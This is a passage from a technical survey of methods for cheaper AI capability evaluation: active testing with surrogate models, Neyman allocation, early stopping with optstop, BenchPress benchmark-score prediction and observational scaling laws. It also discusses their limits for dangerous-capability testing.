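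The main target models were the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, with and without examples in the prompt. Four of the five tasks involved classifying short texts: sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in financial news, subjectivity, and hate speech. The fifth was MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions. On the four classification tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels, LURE's median reduction in squared error relative to random sampling was 32%. Random sampling would need about 47% more labels to match that.

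The surrogate could be much smaller than the target, but the gains varied with how good the target was. Results in the paper's appendix show this variation for a 7-billion-parameter surrogate and a 70-billion-parameter target. The error columns give LURE's squared error after 400 labels as a percentage of random sampling's, so figures below 100% are improvements.

| Task | Accuracy without examples | Error without examples | Accuracy with examples | Error with examples |
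|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 26% | 43% | 94% | 65% |
| Film reviews | 77% | 39% | 94% | 94% |
| Subjectivity | 55% | 49% | 96% | 103% |
| Hate speech | 84% | 50% | 90% | 104% |
| MMLU | 61% | 128% | 65% | 130% |

On the classification tasks, the surrogate roughly halved the error when the target was given no examples. When the same target was given examples, which made it more accurate, the surrogate helped substantially only with financial news. On MMLU, where the surrogate answered 42% of questions correctly, using it was worse than grading randomly chosen answers. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller but newer model, scored 58% on MMLU. As a surrogate, it reduced the error by 21% when the target had no examples, but did not help when the target had them. These results suggest that a much weaker surrogate may not help in testing a frontier model, although they come from old models and simple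 tasks.

Berrada and colleagues also selected items by the surrogate's uncertainty alone, without any answers from the target, and this still worked well in the cases they tried. This would matter most for agent evaluations, where each answer is a long and expensive run, because the evaluator would run the target only on the selected items.

An evaluator normally runs active testing once, so it helps to know how far off that one estimate may be. Berrada and colleagues estimated the expected squared error by resampling the weighted losses many times, and put a 95% interval around it. These intervals contained the true squared error 88% of the time, which is not the rate at which an interval around the model's score would contain the true score. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues point out that the resampling treats the losses as independent, although each selection depends on the earlier ones.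 Their method gives intervals for the score itself, which are valid when the number of labels is large.

### When the labels are wrong

One result in the Llama experiments was much worse than the rest. When the 70-billion-parameter model served as the surrogate for itself on film reviews, with examples given in both roles, the squared error after 400 labels was 3.4 times that of random sampling. Berrada and colleagues examined the 45 reviews, out of 10,000, on which the target gave the official label a probability below 0.7% (a loss above 5), and found that the label was wrong in 75% of them.

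In such a case the surrogate and the target both favour the correct answer, so the program is unlikely to select the review. If it does, the wrong label produces a very large loss, which the weight multiplies by up to 10. With 400 labels, one such review can add about 0.12 to the estimate, when the true average loss is 0.18. Removing the reviews with a loss above 3 solved the problem, which the smaller surrogate did not have.

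That remedy is dangerous for a safety test, because a genuine failure that neither model's probabilities predict looks exactly like a wrong label. Both have a low chance of selection and a very high loss. An evaluator who discards such items to steady the estimate would discard the failures that matter most. Someone has to check each item by hand, as Berrada and colleagues did.

### Answers in free text

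In classification tasks, the surrogate can give a probability to each of a short list of labels, but when a model writes out its reasoning, the same answer can take many forms. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried keeping LURE and selecting items by the surrogate's average uncertainty about each next word fragment. With 100 labels, this did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks.

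They identified two faults in that measure. It counts differences in wording as uncertainty, even when the meaning is the same. Its scores also bunch together near zero, because recent models are so confident about most of what they write.

Semantic entropy deals with the first fault by measuring uncertainty about meaning. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the program groups the answers that mean the same thing. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is −Σ *p* × log *p*. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, even if their wording differs. A split of eight to two gives 0.50, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69.

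LURE still did no better than random sampling with this improved measure. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weights. When the surrogate is consistent on an item but the target is not, the item has a low chance of selection and therefore a large weight, and such mismatches are common between language models.

*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) made LURE work on medical and science questions by turning each multiple-choice question into a true-or-false statement about the option that the target ranked second. Selecting items by uncertainty about that statement, corrected for overconfidence, gave errors about 40% lower than random sampling. Without the correction, the error on one medical dataset was 4.5 times that of random sampling. The method needs a list of options, so it does not extend to essays or laboratory plans.

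### Neyman allocation

Instead of weighting items individually, Liu and colleagues sort the pool into groups by semantic entropy, have an expert grade a random sample from each group, and average the group results, weighted by group size. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, as long as the expert grades at least one item per group.

What remains is to divide the labels between the groups. Let group *h* contain *N*ₕ items whose losses have a standard deviation of σₕ, and let it receive *m*ₕ labels. The variance of the estimate is about

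Σ (*N*ₕ/*N*)² × σₕ²/*m*ₕ.

One more label in group *h* lowers the variance of the estimate by about (*N*ₕ/*N*)² × σₕ²/*m*ₕ². If this gain were larger in one group than in another, moving a label from the second group to the first would improve the estimate. The best division therefore makes the gains equal, which requires *m*ₕ to be proportional to *N*ₕ × σₕ. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. It gives more labels to large groups and to groups with mixed results. In a pass/fail test, a group with failure rate *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p* × (1 − *p*)).

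Suppose a target model fails on 100 of 10,000 prompts. A surrogate flags 500 prompts, which include 80 of the failures, and the evaluator can label only 400 answers. The failure rate is 16% among the flagged prompts and 0.21% among the other 9,500, so the standard deviations are 0.367 and 0.046. Neyman allocation divides the labels in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation, which is 183 for the flagged prompts and 435 for the rest. About 119 labels therefore go to flagged prompts and 281 to the others.

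The table gives the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, in percentage points. The last column shows what the standard error would be if the flagged prompts failed no more often than the others.

| Division of 400 labels | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error | Standard error if the flags are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | about 20 | about 380 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
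| In proportion to group size | 20 | 380 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Cautious version of Neyman | 28 | 372 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Neyman allocation | 119 | 281 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Flagged prompts only | 400 | 0 | no estimate | no estimate |

Random sampling would need about 1,000 labels to reach a standard error of 0.31 points. Using all 400 labels on flagged prompts would find about 64 failures, compared with about 20 under Neyman allocation, but would give no information about the 20 failures outside the flagged group. Neyman allocation also gives little information about them. In 55% of tests, it would find no failures among the 281 unflagged prompts it samples, and the estimate would be around 0.8%. A single failure there would raise the estimate by 0.34 points.

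The calculation used the true failure rates, which an evaluator would not have. Liu and colleagues instead use the surrogate's consistency, the share of its ten answers that agree with the most common one. They average this within each group to get *p*, calculate √(*p* × (1 − *p*)), and add 0.75. Since the square root is at most 0.5, no group can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per item as another. The cautious row of the table shows the result of using the same constant with the true failure rates. This method achieves about half of the possible gain and loses almost nothing if the flags turn out to be worthless.

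### How much Neyman allocation saved

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of academic questions and one of questions about images. In most pairs, the surrogate was a smaller model from the same family as the target, and in one a small version of GPT-5.4 served as the surrogate for the full model. With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling. They also counted the labels needed for equal accuracy:

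| Benchmark | Random sampling | Neyman version | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%, much smaller than the 15-fold and 34-fold reductions in the simulated driving and walking tests, where failures were rare and the predictor had learned from earlier versions of the same agent.

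In a further experiment on MMLU-Redux, grouping the questions and dividing the labels in proportion to group size lowered the squared error by 9%. Neyman allocation lowered it by 16%, and a division based on the target's true results lowered it by 17%, so knowing the right division would have added little. Much larger savings would require a surrogate that better separates the questions the target gets right from those it gets wrong.

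Liu and colleagues chose these questions because a program can extract and check the answers, which let them compare each estimate with the true score. Expert graders may disagree about an open-ended answer, and choosing which answers to grade can't remove that source of error.

### Stopping once the estimate is precise

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop tool saves runs by stopping when more would add too little, rather than by choosing which items to run. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the calculation. As results arrive, the tool fits a statistical model in which each item has its own success rate and items in the same group have similar rates. The model gives a 97% credible interval, the range in which the group's success rate lies with 97% probability if the model is right. By default, the tool stops when that interval is narrower than five percentage points. It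 applies the same kind of rule to repeated runs of a single item.

The second rule covers results too noisy to become that precise. The tool fits a straight line to the recent widths of the interval and stops when the line is almost flat. At the default settings, this rule would not have been triggered in the main experiment.

That experiment planned 2,000 runs for each of nine settings, usually 200 items with ten repetitions each. Pilditch completed all the runs and noted where the tool would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut 59% to 84% of the runs in pass/fail tests and 93% to 97% in tests with continuous scores. The smallest reduction, 57%, was for ratings on a scale. The scores at the stopping point differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. The tool would have fewer runs to cut in a test with fewer planned repetitions.

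In the setting with the largest saving, the tool stopped after 54 runs, so it never ran at least 146 of the 200 items. Skipping items does no harm when they are similar writing tasks and the evaluator wants an average. If each item tested a different dangerous skill, the tool might skip one that the model has. Evaluators can prevent this by putting each skill in its own group.

When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the safeguard multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so testing stops only if the actual width is below one percentage point. In a simplified calculation that treats all items alike, testing a model with no successes would stop after about 70 attempts without the safeguard and 350 with it. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% would have a 71% chance of showing no successes in the shorter test and a 17% chance in the longer one.

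The lowest success rate in the main experiment was about 5%, so the safeguard never activated there. Pilditch tested it on synthetic data with a true success rate of 0.65%. The tool stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7% when the safeguard was off, and after 910 runs with an estimate of 0.8% when it was on. But this test set the safeguard to activate below 10% instead of the default 1%, and an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it at the default. The model also keeps each item's success rate above 0.25% for numerical reasons, which makes it unsuitable for measuring anything much rarer.

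### No tests yet on dangerous capabilities

None of these studies used a dangerous-capability evaluation. The closest were the medical and science questions and the hate speech task, which tested whether a model could recognise hate speech. AISI says it has been exploring uses for optstop, but its published tests used public benchmarks.

Anyone with the complete results of a dangerous-capability evaluation could run such a test without new experiments. They could hide most of the grades, apply LURE or Neyman allocation, and compare the estimate with the full score. The optstop tool already has a mode for replaying finished evaluations.

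The small number of tasks may be a greater obstacle. Active testing needs a pool large enough to choose from. In the label comparison by Liu and colleagues, the smallest budget was 22 labels from a pool of 198 questions, while PaperBench has only 20 papers.

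## BenchPress: predicting the benchmarks that were not run

Active testing still requires the evaluator to run part of every benchmark, so it saves little when there are only 20 tasks. Skipping the whole benchmark and estimating the model's score from its results on other tests would save far more. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) built a predictor called BenchPress to do this.

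BenchPress estimates the missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The table draws on scores published in release announcements, technical reports, model cards and public leaderboards up to May 2026. It merges near-duplicates and leaves out models and benchmarks with few results. Only 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23%) contain a published score.

### Two numbers per model

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the table is approximately rank 2. In a table of exactly rank 2, each model has two numbers (*u*₁ and *u*₂), each benchmark has two numbers (*v*₁ and *v*₂), and every score equals *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂. In that case, 434 numbers would determine all 11,172 cells. Real scores deviate somewhat from this pattern, but a third number per model would not improve the predictions.

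The first number tracks general ability. Models with a high value, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, tend to do well on almost every benchmark. The second distinguishes kinds of work, with coding and long documents at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other.

Part of the evidence comes from small blocks of the table with no missing scores, in which two factors explained 91% to 98% of the variation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the blocks are so small. The one with the most benchmarks had 13 benchmarks and only six models, and two factors would explain more than half of the variation in a block of random numbers that size. The researchers also ran a better test, in which they hid known scores and predicted them with different numbers of factors. The error was lowest with two factors, even when they removed the 17 newest models from the table and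 predicted each one separately from the older models and some of its own scores.

### Filling in a missing score

BenchPress first converts each percentage score *s* to a logit, log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's failures and adds 0.70 to the logit, while going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. It then subtracts each benchmark's average and divides by its standard deviation, which puts easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale.

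On that scale, the prediction for a model on a benchmark is

overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂).

The model offset is how far the model's known scores are above or below the overall average. The benchmark offset is the same measure for a benchmark, but it is zero here because the previous step already subtracted each benchmark's average. The two-factor term corrects for the model's particular strengths and weaknesses.

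To find the *u*s and *v*s, the program starts with random values for the benchmarks and calculates the model values that best fit the known scores. It then holds the model values fixed, recalculates the benchmark values, and keeps alternating. A penalty on large values limits how closely they can fit noise. The final prediction is the average of the predictions from ten random starts.

Suppose the known scores on a benchmark have an average logit of 0.4, equivalent to 60%, and a standard deviation of 1. A new model has an offset of 0.8 and factors of 0.5 and −0.6. The benchmark's factors are 0.4 and 0.5, so the correction is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. The prediction is 0.7 standard deviations above the benchmark's average, or a logit of 1.1, which converts to 75%. Without the correction, the prediction would be 77%.

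### How close the predictions came

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.63 points. Using each benchmark's average as the prediction for every model gave a median error of about 10 points. GPT-5.5, given the scores of five similar models, had a median error of 3.50 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.70 without them, so it may have memorized some of the published scores.

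The researchers also searched for a small set of benchmarks that would best predict scores on all the others. A set of five reduced the median error to 3.93 points: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). A set limited to cheaper benchmarks had a median error of 4.55 points. Both figures somewhat understate the error, because the researchers chose the sets using the same scores on which they measured the error, and counted the benchmarks in each set as predictions with zero error.

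The most realistic test covered 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. BenchPress predicted each model's remaining scores using only the scores of models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores, chosen at random. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

Here too, known scores counted as zero error. The typical model in this test had 34 published scores, so with five of them known, about 15% of its errors were automatically zero. The median error of 4.83 is therefore roughly the 41st percentile of the errors on scores that were actually predicted. The distortion is much larger with ten known scores. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so ten zeros put its median at about the smallest of the real errors, and its reported error of 0.5 points is almost no guide to the error of a typical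 prediction.

### Trust probabilities and intervals

An evaluator who wants to skip a test needs to know how far off the prediction might be. BenchPress uses a second, small model to estimate this. Its inputs include how much the scores predicted by BenchPress and a dozen other methods differ, how many results are available for the model being evaluated and for the benchmark, and how closely other models and benchmarks resemble them. It outputs a risk score, *r*, which is higher when the estimated error is larger.

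To turn the risk score *r* into a trust probability, the program groups past predictions with similar risk scores and calculates the share that fell within a chosen distance of the true score, such as five points. For a 90% interval, it divides each past prediction's error by its risk score and finds the value that 90% of these ratios fall at or below. If that value is 2.7, a prediction with a risk score of 5 gets an interval of 13.5 points on either side. This method, called conformal prediction, produces intervals that contain the true score 90% of the time on average, as long as new cases resemble past ones.

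The risk score helps find the safer predictions. The fifth of predictions with the lowest risk scores had a median error of 1.83 points. But the 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so a model with a predicted score of 40% could plausibly score anywhere from 26% to 54%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that, on 23 benchmarks with many known results, the 80% intervals contained the true score almost exactly 80% of the time. The intervals were wider when fewer other models had taken the benchmark, at 32 points with five models and 23 points with 20. They did not check new and old models separately, so coverage could be lower for a model stronger than all the others.

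Even correct 90% intervals would rarely justify skipping a dangerous-capability test. Suppose the danger threshold lies at the top of the interval, and errors are equally likely in both directions. The chance of a dangerous result is then 5%. If the full test costs $200,000, skipping it saves money on average only if missing a dangerous result would cost less than $4 million.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

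In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied benchmark prediction when the target model is stronger than the known models. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from more than 80 models for each benchmark. The methods could use the known models' results on every question, but only 50 results from the target model.

The simplest method averages the target's results on 50 random questions. Another fits a regression on the known models to predict the full score from those 50 questions, then applies it to the target. Some methods choose the questions more carefully. GP-IRT, for example, groups similar questions, picks one from each group, and combines the results with estimates of the target's ability and the questions' difficulty.

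Zhang and colleagues first drew the known and target models at random from the same collection. They then used the weakest half of the models to predict the best 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
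| Regression on the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression on a random sample reduced the error for similar models by an average of 37% across the benchmarks, but for stronger models it had about three times the error of a plain average. Adding questions hardly helped, which suggests that the error is systematic rather than the result of an unlucky sample. A regression fitted to models that score between 20% and 50% pulls its estimates towards that range, so it underestimates a model that scores 80%, and in a safety test underestimating is more serious than overestimating.

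Searching through 10,000 samples for the best set of questions made little difference in either case. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing the questions matters much less than learning how they relate to the full score. In their averaged results, a plain average with twice as many questions beats every method only for stronger targets, although they write that it does so for similar models too. For similar models, regression on 50 questions had an error of 2.9 points, against 3.3 for a plain average of 100.

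### Augmented inverse propensity weighting

The one method that beat plain averaging overall for stronger targets was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It uses the known models only to adjust for the luck of the sample, much like the correction that Ashouritaklimi and colleagues added to LURE. If the target has answered *n* of *N* questions, the estimate is

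*A* + (1 − *n*/*N*) × (*P*ᵣ − *P*ₛ),

where *A* is the target's average on the sampled questions, *P*ₛ is its average predicted score on those same questions, and *P*ᵣ is its average predicted score on the rest.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the target model answers 30 of 50 random ones correctly, or 60%. Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the target's result on each question, but this example uses a simpler predictor, the share of older models that answered the question correctly. If that share averages 40% on the sampled questions and 45% on the rest, the sample was probably a little harder than the benchmark as a whole. Since 95% of the questions were not sampled, the estimate becomes 60% + 0.95 × 5% = 64.75%.

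The older models are much weaker than the target, but this does not lower the estimate, because the formula uses only the difference between their two averages. Filling in the 950 missing answers with the older models' success rates would have given an overall score of just 45.75%.

The correction can still make a single estimate worse. If different questions are difficult for the target than for the older models, it might also score 60% on the rest of the benchmark, and the estimate would be almost five points too high. With a larger sample, the error shrinks towards zero however poor the predictor is. But the benefit of the correction depends on how well the older models' results predict the target's, which they do less well when the target is stronger. AIPW reduced the error by 30% for similar models and by 13% for stronger ones. Since the error of a plain average is inversely proportional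 to the square root of the sample size, about 15 more random questions would have achieved the same 13% reduction.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) later improved the regressions by choosing questions that are informative about the total score but do not duplicate each other, and by accounting for pairs of questions. This usually gave smaller errors than earlier methods, but it did poorly when results were available from only a few models.

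### Why BenchPress seems to do better

Zhang and colleagues studied how to estimate a model's benchmark score from its answers to a few of the questions, whereas BenchPress estimates the score when the model has answered none of them. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*. An evaluator with 50 answers can always fall back on their average, which isn't possible when the benchmark was not run.

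BenchPress also had recent models to learn from. When it predicted GPT-5.1, the table already contained 59 earlier models, including GPT-5, released three months before. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, removed the models ranked between the known models and the targets. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar effect. BenchPress predicted the newest third of their models less accurately when it learned from the oldest third than when it learned from the middle third. They say that predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone is outside BenchPress's scope, and that observational scaling laws, which relate scores to a few underlying abilities, suit that task better.

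The error measures differ too. Zhang and colleagues reported average errors, which large misses push up. Zeng and Papailiopoulos reported median errors, which would not change if the worst tenth of the errors doubled. Their 90% intervals imply that about one prediction in ten misses by more than roughly 13 points. The error per model also varied about 40-fold across the 84 models. Predictions were worse for models with few known scores or no close match in the table, and a new kind of model is likely to have both problems.

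Helm and colleagues tested low-rank matrix completion, the general method behind BenchPress, on two collections of benchmarks. With half of the results missing, its average error was 10.5 points on one collection and 9.6 on the other. BenchPress had median errors of about 2.9 points on larger tables from the same two sources, though the difference in benchmarks may explain part of the gap. In Helm and colleagues' tests, the average errors rose to 20.8 and 14.4 points with only ten models and a fifth of the tasks tested.

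The same experiments also tested a much simpler method, averaging a model's results on eight questions from the benchmark. Its average errors were 9.2 and 8.1 points, slightly lower than those of matrix completion using no questions from the benchmark. Running a few questions is therefore safer than skipping the benchmark when each question needs little computing or grading. It also gives the evaluator some chance of noticing a badly wrong prediction.

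Helm and colleagues reduced the error on the second collection from 9.6 to 6.9 points by also comparing the text of the models' answers, even when the models had answered different questions. On the first collection, this reduced the error by only half a point.

### Changes in how models are built

A new model may differ from older ones in more than overall ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, tested predictions across successive six-month periods. Once the best models solve every task in a benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish them, so the researchers looked at how the models solved the tasks. A language model compared pairs of transcripts, the full records of the models' work, and judged which showed more ability. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well newer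 models would do on harder tasks.

For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the squared error was 5.3 times smaller than the error from assuming that each new model was only as good as the average older one. That baseline is easy to beat when models are improving. The method worked well for hacking tasks in both periods. But without the models' reasoning, which companies often keep private, the squared error on those tasks rose from 0.20 to 0.75.

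Results from earlier periods were less reliable. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests. Comparisons based on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked through problems at length before answering. An evaluator who used such a predictor to decide which tests to skip would have been most likely to skip one when abilities had just risen sharply.

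Differences between companies can also make predictions less accurate. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) used scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, to predict scores on GPQA Diamond. When the formula was fitted without any models from a company, its predictions for that company's models were off by 9.2 points on average, ranging from 6.5 for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic. This formula is much simpler than BenchPress and uses only one known score. Removing other models from the same company did not clearly reduce the accuracy of BenchPress, which could still use similar models from other companies.

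### Two of the 133 benchmarks

Only two of the 133 benchmarks directly concern safety or a dangerous capability. The safety suite from OLMES, an open collection of tests, mostly checks whether models refuse harmful requests. CyberGym tests whether agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. The table includes no tests for sabotage, deception of overseers, or help with biological or chemical weapons, and no trials with human participants. Some of the general coding and science benchmarks measure skills that an attacker could use, but not whether a model can combine them to cause harm.

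The safety suite also had the weakest link to any other benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos matched each benchmark with the one whose scores correlated with it most strongly. The median of these correlations was 0.97, but the safety suite's was only 0.62, with HumanEval, a test of simple programming. Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends on how its developer trained it to behave, so there is little reason to expect programming skill to predict refusals.

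Even a high correlation can mislead when it is based on few models. A test of professional work and a test of web search had a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that with so few models, nearly any two benchmarks will correlate, because the strongest model tends to come first on both. A dangerous-capability test with results from only five models could look easy to predict for the same reason.

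To add such a test to the table under the same rules, evaluators would need results from at least eight models. That is feasible for written biology questions but much harder for a laboratory trial that costs $1.9 million. Developers are also more likely to run expensive danger tests on their strongest models, so the known results would not be the random sample that standard guarantees for matrix completion assume.

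The published scores may also understate what a model can do. BenchPress uses one standard setting per model, while a test for dangerous capabilities should measure the model's full ability. Amin found that giving GPT-5.4 more computing time, without retraining it, raised its science score by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score would predict. This gain exceeds BenchPress's median error, and a predictor fitted to standard settings would miss it.

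BenchPress could still help evaluators decide which models to test first. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, its predictions put them in the right order 92% of the time. But that figure comes almost entirely from general benchmarks. Evaluators would have to check whether the predicted order is as accurate on dangerous-capability results before using it to leave any model untested.

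## Scaling laws: forecasting agent skills and capabilities not yet visible

The BenchPress researchers suggest predicting a much stronger model's performance from weaker models with a kind of scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its size or to the computing power used to train it. Developers usually obtain a scaling law by training several small models with the same recipe and extending the trend to a larger one. Training these models is expensive and often yields only three to five data points, and the resulting law applies only to models trained with that recipe. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fitted their formulas to about 100 existing public models instead of training new ones.

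### From easy benchmarks to harder tasks

Some developers train much more capable models than others with the same amount of compute, so their models do not all lie on one curve relating compute to ability. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced training compute with a measure of ability calculated from benchmark scores. They collected the scores of 77 models on eight common benchmarks, which covered areas including general knowledge, common sense, school maths and programming. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way.

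Principal component analysis reduced the eight scores to a few weighted sums, called components. The weights are chosen so that the first component varies as much as possible between models and each later one accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks and tracks general ability, the second emphasises maths and coding, and the third mainly reflects coding.

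Within each family, a component *S* rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the training compute *C*:

*S* ≈ *θ* × log *C* + *ν*,

where *θ* and *ν* differ between families. For the first component, this line explained more than 90% of the variation within a family. Compute is measured in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations, which the researchers estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, that gives 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs.

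An S-shaped curve then connects the components to a harder task:

accuracy ≈ σ(*β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *α*), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The *β*s and *α* are the same for all families, so they can be fitted using every model with a score on the harder test. A further parameter lets accuracy level off above zero on tasks where guessing sometimes works. Substituting the first formula into the second gives an ordinary scaling law for each family. It also lets us express any model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it, even when the model's own training compute is secret, as GPT-4's is.

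### Sudden gains in capability

The S-shaped curve could explain abilities that researchers call emergent, which small models seem to lack entirely and larger ones suddenly have. The input to σ is the logarithm of the odds of success. Suppose these log-odds rise by 2 with every tenfold increase in compute, starting from a success rate of 0.1%. The next four rates are 0.7%, 5%, 29% and 75%. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would usually get none or one right. An evaluator who tested only those two and the last would see the ability appear suddenly, even though the log-odds rose steadily with each tenfold increase in compute.

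Success rates rise more steeply on tasks with many steps. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete all 20 steps of a task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it will complete the task 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time.

Ruan and colleagues tested their method on four tasks that earlier researchers had labelled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. By default, they fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and predicted the other 30. Too many of the 47 had already mastered the arithmetic tasks, so for those the researchers lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute and removed the school maths benchmark from the inputs. Predictions from the components were much more accurate than predictions from compute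 alone, and often located the point where accuracy would rise sharply. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the forecasts held up.

The formula was tested on agent tasks by holding out the best 10% of models on two benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. It accurately predicted the overall scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from models that scored more than 10 points lower, and it weighted programming heavily. But two held-out models are little evidence for a general rule, and averaging over many tasks hides errors on individual ones.

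Evaluators need results from several existing models before they can apply the method to a new test. Ruan and colleagues found that they could predict the effect of prompting techniques nearly as well from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47. At $9,500 per run, testing 12 models on PaperBench would cost about $114,000, and running a dozen separate laboratory trials would be infeasible. Some of the models also have to succeed occasionally. In the emergence experiments, the weak models often did only slightly better than chance, but that was enough to show a trend.

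### Six ways to forecast agent benchmarks

A developer scheduling its tests a year ahead has no benchmark scores for the future model and often no public compute figures for its competitors' models, but it knows when past models came out. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares forecasts based on release dates with forecasts based on training compute. It focuses on frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every model released earlier or trained with less compute.

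Two of their six methods go straight from the date or the compute, *x*, to the benchmark score through an S-shaped curve, σ(*ax* + *b*). The other four take two steps. They fit a straight line from *x* to a general measure of ability, *z*, and an S-shaped curve from that measure to the score:

*z* = *cx* + *d*, score = σ(*ez* + *f*).

The measure of ability is either the first principal component or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Combining the two steps gives σ(*ecx* + *ed* + *f*), which has the same shape as the one-step curve. Any improvement therefore has to come from the data. The one-step curve can use only the few frontier models that have taken the benchmark, while the second step of the two-step method can also use weaker models.

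Pimpale and colleagues backtested the methods on 38 models and six general benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models in percentage points, which weights large errors heavily.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
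|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the first principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

These figures come from a small number of frontier models, and some of the test periods lasted only two months. Forecasts a year ahead are likely to be worse. The researchers used Elo ratings rather than the principal component for their own forecasts because nearly all frontier models had a rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate the component.

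They then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs; Cybench, a set of hacking challenges; and RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research on which human experts score 1. They ran 17 models on the first two with a simple agent program that limited each attempt to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the software bugs with this program, while the best public agent built on the same model fixed 62.2%, so they made separate forecasts for simple agents and the best public ones. The last column gives the date, with its 95% interval, when they expect agents to score 90%, or to match the experts on RE-Bench.

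| Benchmark | Simple agents, January 2026 | Best public agents, January 2026 | Strong performance expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The first two dates are for the best public agents. With simple agents, the researchers did not expect a 90% score on SWE-bench Verified until January 2028, almost two years later. An evaluator deciding when to start expensive tests would need to know how much effort users will put into elicitation, which the trend in models does not show.

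### How the forecasts turned out

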